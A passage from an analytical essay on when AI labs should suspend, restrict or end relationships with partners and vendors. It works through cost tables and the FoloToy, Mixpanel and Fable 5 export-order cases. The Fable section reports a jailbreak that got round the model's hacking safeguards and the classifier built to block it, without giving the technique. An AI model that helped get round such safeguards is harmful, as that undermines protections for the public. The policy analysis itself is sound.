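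A cure period is pointless when a partner can't repair the fault, as when EcoHealth couldn't produce notebooks that a Chinese institute refused to hand over. But a partner's inability to fix a fault doesn't necessarily make cutoff urgent. A partner that can't fix its record-keeping can have three months to wind down, unless the records are the public's only protection against a disaster. The lab should also check whether someone else can make the repair, since its own filter would protect the hospitals even if Tarnbrook's engineers couldn't fix the fault themselves.

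Immediate suspension is therefore justified only when serious harm is happening or close and no smaller measure would stop enough of it. A partner's deceit or inability is mostly a reason to end the relationship, which rarely has to happen the same day.

### Thirty days in figures

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the size of the harm. A lab thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a partner has disabled a safeguard, which would cause the public $40,000 of harm a day. Finding out takes 30 days. Suspending the partner for that time would prevent all the harm but cost the lab, the partner and its customers $200,000 in total. Restricting the partner instead would cost $30,000 and prevent 90 per cent of the harm.

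If the lab does nothing, the expected harm is 0.3 × $40,000 × 30, or $360,000. The restriction leaves a tenth of that.

| | Do nothing | Restriction | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the measure | $0 | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm, at $40,000 a day | $360,000 | $36,000 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$360,000** | **$66,000** | **$200,000** |
| Expected harm, at $4 million a day | $36 million | $3.6 million | $0 |
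| **Total** | **$36 million** | **$3.63 million** | **$200,000** |

Suspension and restriction cost the same when a violation causes about $189,000 of harm a day. At $40,000 a day, a lab that can only suspend is still right to do so, but this costs $134,000 more than restriction would. At $4 million a day, the tenth of the harm that restriction fails to prevent costs far more than the entire suspension.

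The choice between restriction and suspension depends more on the estimated daily harm than on proof of the violation. If the harm is $40,000 a day, restriction is cheaper, at a total of $150,000, even when the lab is certain of the violation. If it is $4 million a day, suspension is better once the chance of a violation exceeds about 1.4 per cent. Almost any accusation is that plausible, so a lab that took the $4 million figure on trust would suspend a partner whenever somebody described a frightening enough scenario. The lab therefore needs evidence for the figure, such as a test showing that the unfiltered model gives instructions that a library book doesn't.

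Any estimate of how well the restriction works also needs evidence. At $40,000 a day, the restriction is better than suspension only if it removes more than about 53 per cent of the harm. A lower rate limit may remove almost none of the harm if the danger is a single recipe.

In the table, a dollar lost by a pharmacist counts the same as a dollar lost by the lab, and a small chance of many deaths counts the same as a certain loss equal to its expected value. Someone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight would suspend at a figure below $189,000.

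### After the thirty days

These figures can justify a suspension without justifying a termination. The lab doesn't know on the first day whether the violation is real, but it does by the thirtieth. In seven cases out of ten, it will have found no violation and should restore access at once. If it had terminated those partners' contracts on the first day, it would have lost them all for good.

When the violation turns out to be real, the lab has to judge what the partner will do after repairing it. Suppose that losing the partner permanently would cost everyone $2 million, and that a relapse would run for five days before the lab noticed, doing $20 million of harm at the higher rate. Termination is then worthwhile if the chance of a relapse is above 10 per cent. Two partners that deserved the same suspension may therefore warrant different decisions about termination. If one had an accident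 and reported it, the lab might put the chance of a relapse at 1 per cent, an expected harm of $200,000, and keep the contract. If the other had lied for months, the lab might put the chance at 20 per cent, an expected harm of $4 million, and end the contract.

A lab can also reduce the cost of a suspension by shortening it. If sending an engineer settles the question in three days, the suspension costs perhaps $20,000 instead of $200,000. A lab that wants to suspend partners quickly should therefore pay for fast investigations and set a date by which someone must renew or lift the suspension.

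### FoloToy

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy in November 2025 meets these conditions fairly well. The company's talking bear was on sale to families, and *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?* (Bacon, 2025) reports that OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. A partial measure would have been hard to design, because the bear had also told testers where to find knives, an answer that would be harmless if given to an adult cook. The suspension also did little harm, since a family can do without a talking bear for two weeks much more easily than a hospital can do without its pharmacy assistant.

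The suspension also seems to have made FoloToy take the problem more seriously, though PIRG's publicity may have had as much effect. According to Futurism, the company first promised to withdraw only the bear and then withdrew all its products.

OpenAI alone could not make the toy safe. FoloToy let customers choose between models from several suppliers, and Landymore notes that with a model from the French company Mistral, the bear also told testers where to find knives and pills and explained how to light matches. A family that lost access to OpenAI's model could have kept getting much the same advice from another model.

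It is unclear whether OpenAI later restored FoloToy's access. FoloToy's chief executive told AFP at a trade fair in January 2026 that the company had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, according to Swissinfo's *Brinquedos com IA provocam polêmica e fabricantes prometem reforçar segurança*. He complained that PIRG had used words no child would say, but said FoloToy had used the findings to greatly expand its filters' vocabulary. His statement about GPT-5 suggests that OpenAI restored access, though FoloToy could have reached the model through another company's platform for a time.

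PIRG tested the bear again a year later. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that PIRG found improvements in FoloToy's bear, while a rival's toy rabbit gave sexually explicit information for the second year running. Kiến Thức's *Búp bê AI có thể hướng dẫn trẻ em tìm dao* reports that all seven toys in the new test still told researchers where to find dangerous household objects. The bear was somewhat safer after a short suspension and a return on better terms, but the case can't show that the suspension caused the change, because nobody knows what FoloToy would have done after the bad press alone.

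A ban also does little if the banned developer can sign up again under another name. In March 2026, PIRG tried the sign-up process at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI and found little vetting, according to Futurism.

### Mixpanel

In November 2025, the month it suspended FoloToy, OpenAI also ended its relationship with Mixpanel, a supplier whose software measured how people used the website for OpenAI's API customers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had got into its systems and copied a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI it was investigating, and handed over the affected data on 25 November. The data included names, email addresses, rough locations and account numbers, but no passwords, conversations or payment details. eWeek's *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* traces the attack to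 a fraudulent text message and says Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services while it investigated, and stopped using the company after reviewing the incident. It announced both steps on 26 November, so the whole sequence took at most 17 days. It also began wider security reviews of its other vendors.

Removing Mixpanel couldn't recover the stolen data, but it stopped OpenAI from sending Mixpanel more. That made sense as an interim measure while nobody knew how far the attacker had got. The termination is harder to assess because OpenAI hasn't said whether Mixpanel broke any security term or was merely unlucky. An employee at any replacement vendor could also fall for a fraudulent text message.

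OpenAI treated Irregular far more gently in 2026 than it had treated Mixpanel, although Irregular's error had let models break into real companies. The difference probably had more to do with how useful each vendor was than with how serious its conduct was. Many companies sell web analytics, but hardly any can test the hacking skills of an unreleased model. OpenAI could easily replace Mixpanel, so it had no need to find out whether a milder response would have been enough. Other vendors may conclude that being hard to replace protects them better than being careful.

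### The order against Fable 5

In the best-documented emergency cutoff in AI so far, the US Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic, a supplier. The department had powers that no lab has over a deployer, and Anthropic couldn't turn to a rival government the way a deployer could turn to a rival lab. The case is therefore better evidence about the effects of a sudden cutoff than about when one company should cut off another.

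On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak* for Fable 5, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called the government that evening or the next morning.

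On 12 June, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to comply but no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own staff, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

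This was formally a restriction, since Americans could have kept their access. It became a full cutoff because Anthropic couldn't apply the distinction the government had drawn. An enforcer that wants a narrow measure has to ask the partner what it can carry out, which takes longer than 90 minutes.

Officials cited both danger and Anthropic's attitude. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that the department's letter relied partly on the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and calls the use of export law to restrict access to a model novel. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" and said its handling of the warning had damaged trust. A source familiar with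 the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic disputed both. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. It thought that no lab could release anything if a finding like this were generally enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a fair and transparent process. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

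The evidence tends to support Anthropic's account of the danger, though much of it comes from Anthropic. In the company's later tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with it. Fox Business contradicts Anthropic's account, saying that Amazon and the other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities.

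The two sides also had no agreed scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If such a scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides might have argued about the jailbreak's score. The scale could also have supported a graduated response, with an immediate fix for the worst jailbreaks and an ordinary repair for minor ones.

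The government has a better case about Anthropic's attitude than about the danger. Anthropic had only verbal evidence of a threat, but it could have paused Fable for a weekend while it asked for more, as it later halted its own cyber evaluations within a day of finding worrying transcripts. A weekend's pause would have annoyed customers much less than the 19 days they lost. But a supplier that withdraws its main product whenever an official asks, without hearing why, gives that official a lot of power.

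### The terms of return

The government lifted its measures in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as the company put it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but the government knew who would be using it.

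The department withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised designated agencies earlier access to powerful new models for testing before release.

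The technical repair was modest. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for forbidden requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also stops more innocent coding requests than before, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints from users who found the model worse.

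This repair is a partial measure, and something like it was probably available from the start. Anthropic's classifiers already blocked many harmless requests as a margin of safety. The company could presumably have widened that margin over the first weekend while officials studied the report, though this would have blocked even more harmless requests. If so, the government's order fails the most important condition for an immediate cutoff. Officials who believed that Anthropic would refuse any request might reply that they had no partial measure available.

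### Who pays for a cutoff

Much of the harm from an immediate cutoff falls on people who did nothing wrong. Legion, a Californian start-up that makes drafting software for lawyers, had Canadian staff who lost access to Fable under the order. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) reports that the company sued the government on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. "Existential" looks exaggerated, because Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. A company that had built its product on a single model with no older version would have had a stronger claim. The order was meant to improve security, but it also took Mythos away for two weeks from organisations that used it to find holes in their own defences.

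An enforcer that suspends a partner also loses information about what the partner and its users are doing. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. While the model was off, anyone who wanted help with an attack had to use another company's model, where Anthropic would learn nothing about them. If FoloToy did move its bear to ByteDance's platform, OpenAI could no longer tell what the bear was saying to children.

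A suspended partner may also switch to a less careful supplier, which can reverse the earlier comparison. Suppose there is an even chance that the partner signs up with a rival after a week and runs without any safeguard for the other 23 days. In the case of $4 million of harm a day, this adds an expected $13.8 million to the cost of suspension, bringing it to $14 million, compared with $3.63 million for a restriction the partner would accept. Suspension is better only if the chance of switching is below about one in eight.

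If a partner that loses access can get the same poison recipes from a rival's model, the cutoff hasn't made the public safer. The lab may not see it that way, because harm through a rival's model won't appear in its own records or bring it any lawsuits. Telling other suppliers about the violation would help, but not if the partner can download an open model that nobody supervises. Countries can switch too. Sobhan reports that European politicians called Washington's power over Fable a "kill switch" and a reason to rely less on American AI.

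Finally, an enforcer can use safety as a pretext. OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor after a competitor bought the company showed how hard it is to separate a safety concern from a commercial one. The Fable case raises the same doubt about both Amazon and the government. Amazon develops its own AI models, so it might have gained from a rival's embarrassment, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from it. The government was already in court with Anthropic. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that the defence secretary decided in March to label the company a supply-chain risk, a decision a federal judge later paused. The Irish Times adds that President Trump had said "left-wing nut jobs" ran the company.

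None of this proves bad faith, and motives are difficult to establish. It is easier to ask whether the enforcer treats similar violations alike. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order covered only Anthropic. But if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, the report was no reason to single out Fable. Outsiders can also ask whether the enforcer would accept a narrower measure that removed the danger. The government accepted one after 18 days. OpenAI would have had to do something similar with Cursor to show that safety was its only concern.

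### Leaving as a last resort

Companies have faced the same question for much longer with suppliers that use forced labour or poison rivers. The best-known answer is in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They have no legal force, but many laws and company policies borrow from them.

Under the commentary to Principle 19, a company that finds a partner abusing human rights should first use its *leverage*, meaning its ability to change what the partner does. If it has too little, it should try to gain more, for example by offering training or joining with other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the more quickly the company needs to see change before it decides whether to leave.

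Cutting off a partner can count as a "last resort" even if the company hasn't tried every milder measure first. Under the principles, the company only needs a good reason to think that milder measures won't work in the time available. A lab that suspended Tarnbrook on the first day would meet this standard if it had no means of screening, but not if it could have screened and didn't bother to.

The European Union turned part of this into law with its 2024 directive on corporate sustainability due diligence. The original directive required a company that couldn't prevent a severe harm in its supply chain by other means to suspend the relationship and, if there was no reasonable prospect of improvement, end it. Amendments adopted in February 2026 removed the duty to terminate and kept suspension as the last resort. A company doesn't have to suspend the relationship if doing so would foreseeably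 cause manifestly more severe harm than the harm it is trying to stop. If it does suspend, it has to give reasonable notice, limit the damage and keep the decision under review.

Supporters of the amendment can argue that a suspended supplier still has a reason to improve, and that its workers may still get their jobs back. The obvious objection is that suppliers now know the law will never require a customer to drop them. The evidence from Gap's factories, where help alone had no measurable effect, gives that objection some force, although customers can still choose to leave.

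The directive will apply from July 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, or to non-EU companies with that much turnover in the EU. It mainly covers dealings with suppliers, so a very large lab might have to follow it with a testing vendor or a cloud provider, but probably not with a customer like Tarnbrook. It concerns harm to human rights and the environment, so it wouldn't apply to a vendor that only broke a confidentiality rule.

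### Partners too important to lose

The Guiding Principles call a partner *crucial* if it provides something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. A company may stay with such a partner while the abuse continues, as long as it can show that it keeps trying to reduce the harm and accepts any reputational, financial or legal consequences of the relationship. This standard is hard to meet for a company that doesn't want to discuss the abuse. It fits the relations between AI labs and cloud providers fairly well.

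Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models to cloud customers. If Amazon closed Anthropic's account over a safety violation, it would lose a major customer and a popular product, and its stake would lose value. If Anthropic left Amazon over a security lapse, it would lose computing power and access to many buyers. Either cutoff would badly damage both companies, so neither can credibly threaten one. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to News Anyway, which makes sense only if it is buying a vast amount of computing power. SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, so part of Anthropic's supply now comes from a competitor.

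A partner in this position may do as Amazon did in June, when it took its concern about Fable to the government, which could act without losing an investment. Regulators too weak to act alone similarly enlist others, and an investor that reports a fault against its own interest is more believable than a rival. But Amazon then had no control over the result. A company that takes a complaint to a more powerful enforcer may get a far harsher measure than it would have chosen.

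Smaller measures remain credible between two companies that depend on each other too much to separate. A lab that distrusts a provider's security can move the weights of its most dangerous model elsewhere and leave its ordinary work where it is. A provider can decline to offer a lab's next model to its customers until an outside auditor has checked the safeguards. Either step sacrifices at most a small part of the relationship. The people who manage one company's investment in the other should stay out of the decision, for the same reason that Tarnbrook's account manager should not grade Tarnbrook's violation.

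A lab can also pay to become less dependent on its main cloud provider. Suppose that leaving in a hurry would cost the lab 100 units, or only 30 if it already had some capacity ready with a second provider, and that this reserve costs 1 unit a month. As insurance alone, the reserve pays for itself if the chance of a forced exit is above about 1.4 per cent a month, or 16 per cent a year. Few labs would estimate the chance to be that high. The reserve is easier to justify if the risk of losing the account also makes the main provider work harder to prevent serious lapses. The provider has to believe that the lab could really leave, so the lab should run part of its work on the second provider's machines from time to time.
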